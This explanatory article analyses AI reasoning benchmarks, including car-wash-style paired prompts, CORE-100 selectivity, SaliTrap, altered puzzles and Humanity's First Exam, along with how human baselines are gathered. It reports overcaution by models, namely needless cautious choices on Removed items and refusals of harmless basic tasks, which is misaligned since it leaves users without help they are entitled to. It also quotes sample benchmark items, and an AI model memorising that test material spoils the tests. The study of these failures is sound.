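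The grammar test shows most clearly what consistency adds. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded". A program for analysing sentences scored 64.7% on the originals and 46.0% on the edited versions, but got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. If its successes on the two versions had been unrelated, it would have got both right in about 30% of pairs. The shortfall suggests a fixed preference, because a program that always attaches the phrase to "talks" gets exactly one of these two sentences right.

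Gardner and colleagues advised against checking a model's answers while writing the edits, because the set would then reflect that model's quirks. They also warned that, as with any finite test, passing a contrast set doesn't prove that a model has the skill.

### The car wash 50 metres away

The car-wash question comes from a February 2026 post on the social network Mastodon. The poster tried four chat assistants, and all of them recommended walking. Four days later, Wunderlich published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many providers' models. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models answered "drive". In ten further runs of each model, 5 models answered "drive" every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never.

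Perplexity's Sonar was one of the 11, but its reason for driving was unrelated to where the car was: walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In each of the next ten runs, it gave the same argument but answered that the user should walk.

Wunderlich also put the same question, with the same two options, to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% chose to drive. Careless clicking may explain some of the errors, but it could explain all of them only if 57% of the participants chose at random. People are evidently more likely to get the question right if they stop to think about it.

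Other experiments tested instructions meant to fix the failure. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, moved the car wash to 100 metres away and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six sets of instructions, 20 times each. The most useful addition was STAR, a job-interview technique for setting out the situation, task, action and result.

| Instructions | Runs that said drive (of 20) |
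|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Adviser, with STAR | 17 |
| Adviser, with STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 |

The facts included that the car was parked in the user's driveway, but the model usually failed to use them. Jo attributes STAR's success to making the model write down the goal before it chooses. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct runs, and in terms of the person in the three failures. The difference between 6 and 17 is too large to put down to luck. Jo also credits the facts and the background with separate improvements, but those rest on two runs and one run, which is too few to tell.

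The fix mostly failed in a real product's prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the same STAR steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line prompt, the model answered "drive" in all 100 runs. When the steps were part of the 60-plus-line prompt for Jo's interview-coaching software, the model answered "drive" in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

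Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for pushing the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, one response opened with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the STAR steps, noticed that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. But none of the 20 responses with the first profile mentioned this problem, and most of the wrong ones should have if the reasoning had merely come too late. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, and Jo didn't remove these instructions one at a time to see which mattered. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the technique may have contributed little to its perfect score. The experiments do show how much the harness matters, since changing the surrounding instructions took the same model's score on the same question from 100% to 0%.

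None of these experiments included the matching gift-card errand, for which walking is the better answer.

### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues began their study of the car-wash question by looking at how distance affects the choice. They used seven open models, which let researchers read off the probability of each possible next word. For each prompt they calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

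which is positive when the model favours walking. They did this at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. Driving to the car wash is right at any distance, so s should always be negative there. For coffee, it should start positive and fall.

| Model | s at 10 m, car wash | s at 10 m, coffee | Shortest distance favouring driving, car wash | Shortest distance favouring driving, coffee |
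|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gave walking to the car wash about 130 times the probability of driving. Six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres, the distance in the main version of the question. Their preference for walking weakened as the distance grew on both errands, and the need to bring the car lowered s by a roughly constant amount. These models weighed that need against the short distance, when it should have decided the answer by itself.

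GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues still count it as right for the wrong reason, because its preference for driving there also grew with distance. This seems too harsh, since a stronger preference for driving over longer distances is not a mistake, and up to 200 metres the model correctly favoured walking for coffee and driving to the car wash. A better reason for doubt is that it answered "drive" in only one of ten runs of Wunderlich's test, where it had to give its reasoning. Li and colleagues measured a choice between two words with no written reasoning, which may not match the answer a model gives a user.

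### Why loose pairs were not enough

To see how widespread the problem was, Li and colleagues built a 500-prompt test called HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark). In its 142 main scenarios, one option has an attractive feature, such as a short distance or a low price, that conflicts with an unstated requirement. For example, a nearby shop may not offer the service, or a person may be unable to carry the object. Another 141 prompts remove the requirement. The rest vary how tempting the wrong option is or how plainly the prompt hints at the requirement, or contain no conflict.

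Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. Their accuracy averaged 84.2% on the main scenarios, but only 61.5% when an object had to be present, as in the car wash question. Averages for the other kinds of requirement ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%. On 19 scenarios written in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the wrong option became less tempting, which fits the results for distance.

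When the requirement was removed, average accuracy fell to 73.9%. This may be because models favour the more demanding option by default, and got some of the main scenarios right only for that reason. HOB can't establish this because its rewrites also changed other details. In one main scenario, the user needs the car washed before a road trip, and the car wash is five minutes from the user's apartment. In the rewrite, the user needs to pick up a gift card for a friend's birthday, and the apartment isn't mentioned. Any of these changes might have affected the answer.

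The team later checked 100 of these pairs against the standard for its next test, CORE-100, and only four passed. The two versions in a pair had to differ in length by no more than two words and score at least 0.80 for character similarity.

| | HOB | CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in length | 10.2 words | 0.25 words |
| Average character similarity | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Pairs that meet the length limit | 13 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
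| Pairs that meet the similarity limit | 7 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Pairs that meet both | 4 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

### How the team made the CORE-100 pairs

CORE-100 has 100 scenarios, each with an Active version, in which the hidden requirement applies, and a Removed version, in which a single edit removes that requirement. In one pair, the edit replaces "couch" with "lamp", which a person can carry. The goal, the question and the two options stay the same.

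The team drafted the texts with Claude, but people decided the correct answers. Five trained raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. The team kept a scenario only if at least four of the five raters preferred the same action and were reasonably confident about it. The preferred action also had to reverse between the Active and Removed versions. Two auditors then compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

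These rules removed some scenarios that relied on a doubtful requirement. One assumed that household bleach can't chlorinate a swimming pool, which it can. Another assumed that jewellery shops don't replace watch batteries, which many do. A model would have lost marks for taking these facts into account. The raters also scored how natural each text sounded. The team lowered its planned minimum for this score from 4 to 3 out of 5 because the original limit would have excluded every scenario.

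The team froze the surviving scenarios in three batches and recorded a digital fingerprint of each batch before any model answered it. If anyone had later reworded an item to catch a particular model, the batch would no longer have matched its fingerprint. The team also registered its main analysis in advance.

Each scenario has two further versions that add a clause to the Active text. One clause states the requirement, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry. The other is an irrelevant clause of similar length, for example that the couch has a grey cover. The irrelevant clause hardly affected any model. Compared with the irrelevant clause, stating the requirement raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, so these models could often use the fact once the text stated it.

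### Selectivity

Ten models answered every version seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labelled options. If p(Active) and p(Removed) are how often a model chose the more demanding action in each version, its selectivity is

S = p(Active) − p(Removed).

Li and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions:

balanced accuracy = [p(Active) + 1 − p(Removed)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2.

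Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding action in 100% of Active runs, the best result of any model. But it also chose that action in 18.4% of Removed runs, where it was needlessly cautious. Its selectivity is 1 − 0.184 = 0.816, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.816) / 2 = 90.8%, which puts it fourth.

| | p(Active), % | p(Removed), % | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 11.7 | 0.876 | 93.8 |
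| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 12.1 | 0.843 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 16.7 | 0.826 | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 18.4 | 0.816 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 0.610 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 39.4 | 0.410 | 70.5 |
| Human raters | 96.5 | 9.8 | 0.867 | 93.3 |

The order of the top four is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for selectivity are 0.74 to 0.89 for Opus and 0.82 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so these models might have ranked differently on another 100 scenarios. The raters' score is also somewhat inflated, because the team used the same ratings to choose the items.

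There is much stronger evidence that testing only the Active versions overrates these models. The amount by which it does so is

p(Active) − balanced accuracy = (rate of needless caution − rate of missed requirements) / 2.

For GPT-5.4, which missed the requirement in 8.4% of Active runs, this is (30.6 − 8.4) / 2 = 11.1 percentage points. The difference was positive and statistically significant for all ten models.

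Opus's errors were systematic. It answered 95% of the prompts correctly in all seven runs, and each of the rest correctly in at most four. In 19 scenarios, it usually chose the demanding action in both versions, as if the edit had made no difference.

Needless caution usually does less harm than the opposite mistake. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks to get the car washed comes home with a dirty car. Selectivity weights both errors equally, so it is a poor guide to how much harm a model's advice would do, but it does measure whether the answer depends on the fact that should decide it.

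Some models still made the original car-wash mistake. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of Active runs that required an object to be present, and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, although both scored 100% on three of the other four kinds of requirement. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on these scenarios. On average, models chose driving 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted.

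### Testing the fixes on both versions

Li and colleagues then tested three general instructions on four of the models: to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically significant gain in selectivity, an increase of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 when it was told to break the goal into steps.

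A test with only Active items would have missed some of the harm. Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's Active score almost unchanged but made the model needlessly cautious in another 4.9% of Removed runs. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent place or object was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, again with almost no change in the Active score.

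Averaging both kinds of item together can also mislead. On HOB, the instruction to list conditions raised the share of all 500 prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten attempts, from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the main scenarios, which the instruction was meant to help with, that share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall share still rose because the model improved greatly on prompts without the requirement.

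These results don't refute Jo's finding about STAR, which Li and colleagues did not test. The format of CORE-100 may also have made the instructions less effective. Responses had to give the choice on the first line, so a model that didn't reason beforehand had to choose before it could list anything. Jo blames this same order for the failure of STAR in the longer prompt.

### Traps without a matching version

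SaliTrap, a larger test from July 2026, covers newer models but has no pairs. Wu, Xue and colleagues (*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, 2026) wrote 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise and surrounded each with numbers that could tempt a model to calculate. In one kind of request, the user wants to ignite a lighter 50 metres under water. In another, the user hopes to prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. To pass an item, a model must point out the problem and not carry out the task.

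Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the twelve models scored below 30%. Many responses pointed out the problem but carried out the task anyway, which GLM-5.1 did on 44% of items. When the researchers asked about the relevant facts without the surrounding task, the models could often supply them, so missing knowledge explains only some of the failures.

The low scores are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers kept an item only if a strong reasoning model had failed it. When the model passed an item, they rewrote it to hide the problem better. Gardner and colleagues advised against this practice, though it suits the stated aim of exposing weaknesses. SaliTrap also has the same gap as a car-wash test without the gift card, because a model that objected to every request would score 100%. Adding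 a version of each request that can be carried out, such as lighting the lighter on the beach, would show whether a model objects only when it should.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

An edit can also remove the difficulty from a problem that models may have memorised. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious.

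In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because two of the counts would have to reach zero, which would make the difference between them zero. Each meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. The differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can't turn any of these into zero.

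The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon, so the answer is yes.

All ten models did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, OpenAI's o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the drop is still informative because the edits were meant to make the problems easier. When Huang and colleagues edited competition problems so that the usual method failed, the new problems were often harder as well, so the lower scores could have come from the added difficulty or from models relying on the usual method.

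The team rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in new settings to check whether the familiar wording had caused the errors. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model tested did better on the rewritten puzzles, which suggests that the resemblance to famous puzzles had caused some of the errors. It doesn't seem to explain the whole drop in scores. On these 64 puzzles, o1 scored 77% on the originals, 50% on the easy versions and 59% on the easy versions in new settings, so it regained only a third of what it had lost. Human scores on the same puzzles would help show whether the rest of the drop comes from bad reasoning or from puzzles that are less obvious than the team intended.

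The chameleon puzzle also shows a weakness of marking only the final answer. o1 correctly answered yes to the easy version, but it did so by working through the argument for the original and finding that the argument no longer ruled out a single colour. That doesn't prove that the chameleons can all become one colour, and o1 never mentioned the simple pairing that proves it.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

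A tester can also change the rules of the task instead of a fact in the question. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. In base 9, 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81, because 5 + 6 makes one nine and two units. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, and a chessboard on which the knights and bishops swap starting places. A model that understands addition should manage in any base, while one that has memorised common sums will do well only in base 10.

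The team also checked whether the models had understood the new rule, for example by asking for the next number after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed, but it and the three other models from 2023 did much worse under the changed rules. Arithmetic scores sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems but did not close it.

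Wu and colleagues acknowledge one objection, that the changed rules may make the task harder. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. But this doesn't easily explain why the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11. Familiarity is a more likely reason, since bases 8 and 16 are common in computing.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) use a different task to argue that difficulty explains the errors. Critics of their earlier work had given models letter puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n. For example, if "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", because the last letter moves one place along the new alphabet. GPT-4 did worse on these puzzles than on ones that used the normal alphabet, and the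 critics concluded that it relied on similar puzzles in its training data.

Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires the solver to find each letter's position, and that language models were known to count badly. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code, which it used to look up the positions. The people in the study also found puzzles with jumps of two places harder than those with jumps of one, so unfamiliar rules can mean extra work for people too.

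But the comparison doesn't isolate counting. Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length first, which alone may have helped. A cleaner test would let both versions reason equally freely and would show a number beside each letter in both the normal and the shuffled alphabet. If the model still did worse with the shuffled alphabet, trouble finding positions probably wouldn't be the cause.

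## Collections of questions that people find easy

A model may fail a competition problem because it lacks the knowledge, the problem takes many steps, or it reasons badly, and you can rarely tell which from the wrong answer alone. Easy questions largely rule out the first two explanations, because an ordinary person can answer them in a minute without training. They also call for a higher standard than research-level mathematics, where nobody expects 100%. A model that counts five mugs correctly only nine times in ten is hard to trust with anything that depends on counting.

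Both advantages disappear if people don't find the questions easy, and testers have often checked this only lightly. The evidence comes from nine people for SimpleBench and from the author's judgement for BrainBench. Humanity's First Exam had four people try one question from each family.

### SimpleBench and its nine participants

SimpleBench consists of trick questions and questions about space, time and social situations, which its team says need no more than high-school knowledge. The *SimpleBench* page from the research group Epoch AI describes 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. A model answers every question five times, and its score is its average accuracy. The standard prompt includes instructions to think step by step and to "always pick the most realistic answer", which may help the model avoid some of the traps.

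Models have improved quickly on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 76.4%. In June 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko listed Claude Fable at 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%. The human baseline is 83.7%. The SimpleBench team has since struck out its website's claim that people outperform every tested model, so a newer model has presumably passed the human baseline.

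It is unclear how much it means for a model to pass the human baseline of 83.7%. The baseline comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average person's score would extend nearly 8 points either side of the baseline, a range that would include even Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score.

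The 83.7% average also doesn't show why people missed about one question in six. If most of their errors fell on the same few dozen questions, those questions aren't easy, and a model's failures on them are weak evidence about its basic reasoning. If the errors were scattered, they were probably slips, so a careful person could get close to 100% and that average would be too low a standard.

### BrainBench and its three runs

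Yuzhe Tang of Georgia Tech published *BrainBench* in March 2026. It has five questions for each of 20 reasoning traps. In one question, someone whose internet connection is down wonders whether to google the solution or call the provider. Tang reports accuracy (the share of all runs that were correct) and consistency (the share of questions a model got right in every run).

The paper describes ten runs per question, but its results are consistent with three. It reports 300 answers per model, or three for each of 100 questions. The scores for each trap also vary in steps of 6.7 points, or one answer in 15, which matches five questions run three times each. The last column below gives the consistency each model would have if its errors were independent and equally likely on every question.

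| Model | Accuracy, % | Consistency, % | Expected consistency over three runs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3 | 74.0 | 52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3 | 58.0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7 | 63.0 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7 | 27.0 | 6 |

All four models were far more consistent across runs than independent errors would produce, so they mostly failed the same questions repeatedly. Opus with extended thinking got 74 questions right in all three runs, which accounts for 222 of its 241 correct answers. The other 19 correct answers came from at most 19 of the remaining 26 questions, so it failed at least seven questions in all three runs.

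The small number of runs matters more for the results on individual traps. Tang found that extended thinking helped overall but hurt on some traps, and suggested that the models were overthinking. GPT-5.4's largest drop, 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, is four answers out of 15. A single question that went from always right to always wrong would account for three of those four.

*BrainBench* has no human baseline, as Tang acknowledges, but it says that every human immediately sees the need to drive a rental car back to an agency across the street. Wunderlich's survey makes this doubtful, since more than a quarter of respondents chose to walk to the car wash. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking scored 73% on the five *BrainBench* questions of this kind.

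At least one of these questions also has a debatable answer. In it, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the user asks whether to walk or sail there. The official answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. But a boat that needs repairs may not be fit to sail, and its owner might sensibly walk over to ask first. A few people answering these questions would probably have raised this objection.

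### How Humanity's First Exam chose its questions

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and sorted the skills involved into 23 kinds, such as counting objects, reordering text and recognising that an event never happened.

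They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each meant to test one skill. A seed had to be simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) tried each seed four times, and the team kept a seed only if at least one of these 20 attempts was wrong.

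The team wrote four variants of each seed. Like the seeds, each variant had to make at least one model fail, but the panel now also included Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how many questions remained after each later stage.

| Stage | Families | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds with four variants that made a model fail | 315 | 1,575 |
| At least three of four people solved the seed | 251 | 1,255 |
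| Audit for ambiguity, wrong answers and mismatched variants | 136 | 680 |
| One variant dropped from each family | 136 | 544 |

The audit rejected 115 (46%) of the 251 families that had passed the check with people. Good models will appear to fail a question whose answer key is wrong, so a tester who keeps questions because good models fail them also collects broken ones. Anyone who selects questions this way needs an equally thorough audit.

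Of the final 544 prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only. The team published 112 and keeps the rest private.

The variants are less tightly controlled than most of those in earlier sections. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The three variants ask for the colours of the third letter of each word, every vowel, and the second consonant of each word, and each uses a different picture. All four prompts test whether a model can pick out letters and name their colours. But if a model fails only one, the cause could be the picture, the instruction or the colours, so the family doesn't isolate the effect of a superficial feature.

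### Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen

Each model answers every prompt six times. The main score for a family is the chance that four answers drawn from each prompt's six, sixteen in all, are all correct. It is the product of the pass^4 estimates for the four prompts:

family pass^4 = pass^4(seed) × pass^4(variant 1) × pass^4(variant 2) × pass^4(variant 3).

This rule is severe. As in the queue example, one error in six runs cuts a prompt's pass^4 to 1/3, so a model with 23 correct answers out of 24 scores 1/3 on the family. Two errors on the same prompt reduce the score to 1/15, and three reduce it to 0.

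The table compares family scores for some of the 18 models with two calculations. The first assumes that all sixteen answers are independent, so it raises the single-attempt accuracy to the sixteenth power. The second allows for a model repeatedly failing the same prompt, but assumes that results on the four prompts in a family are independent of each other. It raises the average pass^4 of the individual prompts to the fourth power, as Kelly and colleagues do. All figures are percentages.

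| Model | Single attempt | All answers independent | Prompts independent | Actual family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 70 | 90 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 65 | 84 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 59 | 84 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 59 | 81 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 49 | 77 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 34 | 70 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 23 | 59 | 63.0 |

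The first five models average 85.8%, far above the first calculation. Almost all of that gap lies between the two calculations, so it comes from models failing the same prompt repeatedly. The actual scores are only a few points above the second calculation, which means that failing one prompt hardly predicts failing the other prompts in its family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one prompt.

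GPT-6.2 Astra is the extreme case, with very few random slips. Averaged across prompts, it has a 97.9% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right and a 97.5% chance of getting all four right. Nearly all its lost marks come from about 11 prompts, spread over about ten families, that it almost never solves. GPT-6.2 Sol is slightly more likely to get at least one attempt right (98.4%) but less likely to get all four right (95.8%).

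Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the basic skill but fail to use it consistently. They point out that the top models almost always get at least one of the sixteen answers in a family right. But that is a very lenient test of skill, because a model could pass it by solving only the easiest of the four prompts or by guessing well once. Astra's roughly 11 prompts look like tasks it can't do, at least as presented.

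Different models also tend to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The family's other three prompts produced 11 wrong answers in total. The variant passed the team's audit, so it may expose a weakness that many models share. But the four people who checked each family saw only its seed, so it's unclear whether people find this variant as easy as the others.

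### Mostly a test of seeing

Claude Fable 5.2 classified a sample of the failed responses and attributed 73% of all wrong answers to errors in visual perception, including 31% to misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting objects. Fable was one of the models tested, but Gemini 4 Carbon classified the same responses and attributed 72% to the same cause. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

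These failures would matter to anyone who relied on a model to read a gauge or count stock. But they are weaker evidence of bad reasoning, because a model that sees five keys where there are six can reason correctly and still give the wrong total. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise, which is closer to the flaws in earlier sections.

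The exam has too few questions to measure such flaws precisely. Only 18 of its 136 families fall under reasoning and language, and two of those concern logical deduction. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon tie for first on the 18 families at 88.9%, the equivalent of failing two. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%.

More reasoning effort seems to help models much more on mathematical and rule-following tasks than on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised it from low to high for Gemini 4 Carbon, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. The overall effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 32.3 points on all families combined, while Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at both settings.

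Some failures were refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0% because one refusal can make a whole family fail. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because a model shouldn't refuse harmless basic tasks. That is reasonable for measuring usefulness, but a tester looking for reasoning flaws should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

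### How easy people found the exam

Four people tried each of the 315 candidate seeds. They could use pen and paper or a plain notepad, but no calculator, search engine or AI, and they worked at their own pace. Nobody answered a question that they had written or reviewed. They gave 1,260 answers, of which 80.3% were correct, and typically took a minute and a half per question.

People averaged 80.3% on the 200 candidate seed questions, which is low for questions chosen to look absurdly simple, so the team dropped the 64 seeds that fewer than three of the four people had solved. On the 136 seeds in the final exam, people were right 90.8% of the time, but this figure is too high because the team used the same answers to select the seeds. Even if every candidate had been equally hard, with each person 80.3% likely to solve it, the seeds that happened to get three or four correct answers would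 have averaged 88%. Measuring how easy the selected seeds are would require new people to answer them.

Four answers are also too few to show that any single question is easy. A question that 40% of people get wrong has a 48% chance of passing the three-out-of-four rule, and one that 95% of people solve has a 99% chance. The rule therefore rarely rejects easy questions but lets in many harder ones.

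The 18 models, including the small ones, averaged about 90% on the same final seeds, so the human results don't show that people get these questions right and models get them wrong. Someone with 90.8% accuracy who made independent errors would get sixteen answers in a row right only 21% of the time, worse than every model but one. People's errors probably aren't independent, and nobody has measured a human family score. Even so, the gap between a model's 85.8% and 100% doesn't measure how far the model is behind people.

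People and models make mistakes on different tasks. On the candidate seeds, people scored lowest on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and highest on vision (84%). The order was reversed for the models, which averaged 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 83% on vision on the final seeds. The absolute scores aren't comparable, because the models answered a smaller, cleaned-up set. Across 19 narrower skills, the correlation between the human and model rankings was −0.64. People were weakest at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while object counting was among the easiest skills for people and the hardest for models.

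Even on easy questions, people make mistakes when the task is tedious, such as listing every capital letter in a sentence, so human performance is a poor standard for these tasks. A model's failure on them is still interesting because a computer program could do them perfectly. People count and read pictures quickly and mostly correctly, so a model that does worse than people on those tasks has an actual weakness.

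### Keeping questions because a model failed

Selecting questions that models fail is efficient, because if a model fails one easy question in a hundred, 544 randomly chosen easy questions would produce only about five failures, too few to show any pattern. But the selection also lowers the scores. Kelly and colleagues say that their prompts are not a representative sample of everyday questions, so a 3% failure rate on them doesn't mean that a model fails 3% of the easy questions people ask it. To estimate that rate, we would need to know at least how many candidate questions the panel answered perfectly, which the paper doesn't report.

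Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose that six equally good models each fail a fixed 5% of easy questions, that their failures are unrelated, and that a question enters the test only if at least one of the five models on the panel fails it. Then 22.6% of the questions enter the test. Each panel model fails 5/22.6 of these, or 22%, and so scores 78%. The sixth model, which is no better, scores 95%.

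If all six models failed exactly the same questions, the test would contain only questions that all of them fail, and they would all score zero. The more that models share their failures, the more the selection lowers every model's score, and the less it disadvantages the panel in particular. The exam results suggest that models share some of their failures, since they fail the same prompts more often than chance would predict.

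The real seed filter was looser than this example because it required only one error in 20 attempts. If every attempt had a 3% chance of a random slip, 46% of questions would pass without exposing any repeatable flaw. The filter also counted errors by weak models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the smallest model on the panel, scored only 64.7% on single attempts at the final exam, even at high effort, so its errors could have let in many questions that the other models answered correctly.

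None of the 18 models in the main comparison was in either panel used to choose the questions, which avoids the most obvious unfairness. Comparisons with older models are less reliable. GPT-5.5, which was used to choose the questions, has a family score of 51.7%, against 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of that 41-point difference is progress, but some may come from choosing questions that GPT-5.5 had failed. The same problem affects the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (24.6%).

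The selection may also indirectly favor some companies' models. The panel for the variants had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam contains more questions that Gemini and Claude models tend to fail than questions that GPT models tend to fail. OpenAI's models take three of the top four places. They may be better, but the published averages can't rule out that the selection helped them. Comparing the companies' models only on questions that GPT-5.5 had failed, and then only on questions that a Claude or Gemini model had failed, would show whether the ranking depends on which models were used to select the questions.

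Kelly and colleagues note as reassurance that models do about equally well on seeds and variants, but this doesn't address the bias, because both had to make a panel model fail. When a family had no flagged variant to drop, the team also removed a redundant variant that models passed most often, which lowers the family scores a little further.

A tester who selects questions because models fail them can limit the damage by adding a random sample of equally easy questions that have not been screened on any model. The selected questions help to find flaws, and the random ones give a rough idea of how common those flaws are. Google is instead looking for more failures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a public contest, open until 15 December, offers $50,000 in Kaggle merchandise for everyday questions that today's models get wrong.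 These questions will keep the exam difficult, but if they enter a future version, the models that contestants used to find them will be at the same disadvantage as the old panel.

### Getting a human baseline worth comparing with

Human scores depend heavily on how testers collect them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report mentioned a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

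To measure how much such details matter, the team took 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks and reduced each to two answer options. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before the image or only after it.

| Image shown | Question first shown | Human accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9 |
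| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7 |
| As long as the person liked | After the image | 75.8 |
| As long as the person liked | Before the image | 81.0 |

On one benchmark, people's scores differed by 24 points between the best and worst testing conditions. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse and didn't know the question, but only 6 beat those who read the question first and took their time. Whether a model is "better than people" can therefore depend on how the people were tested, which few reports describe.

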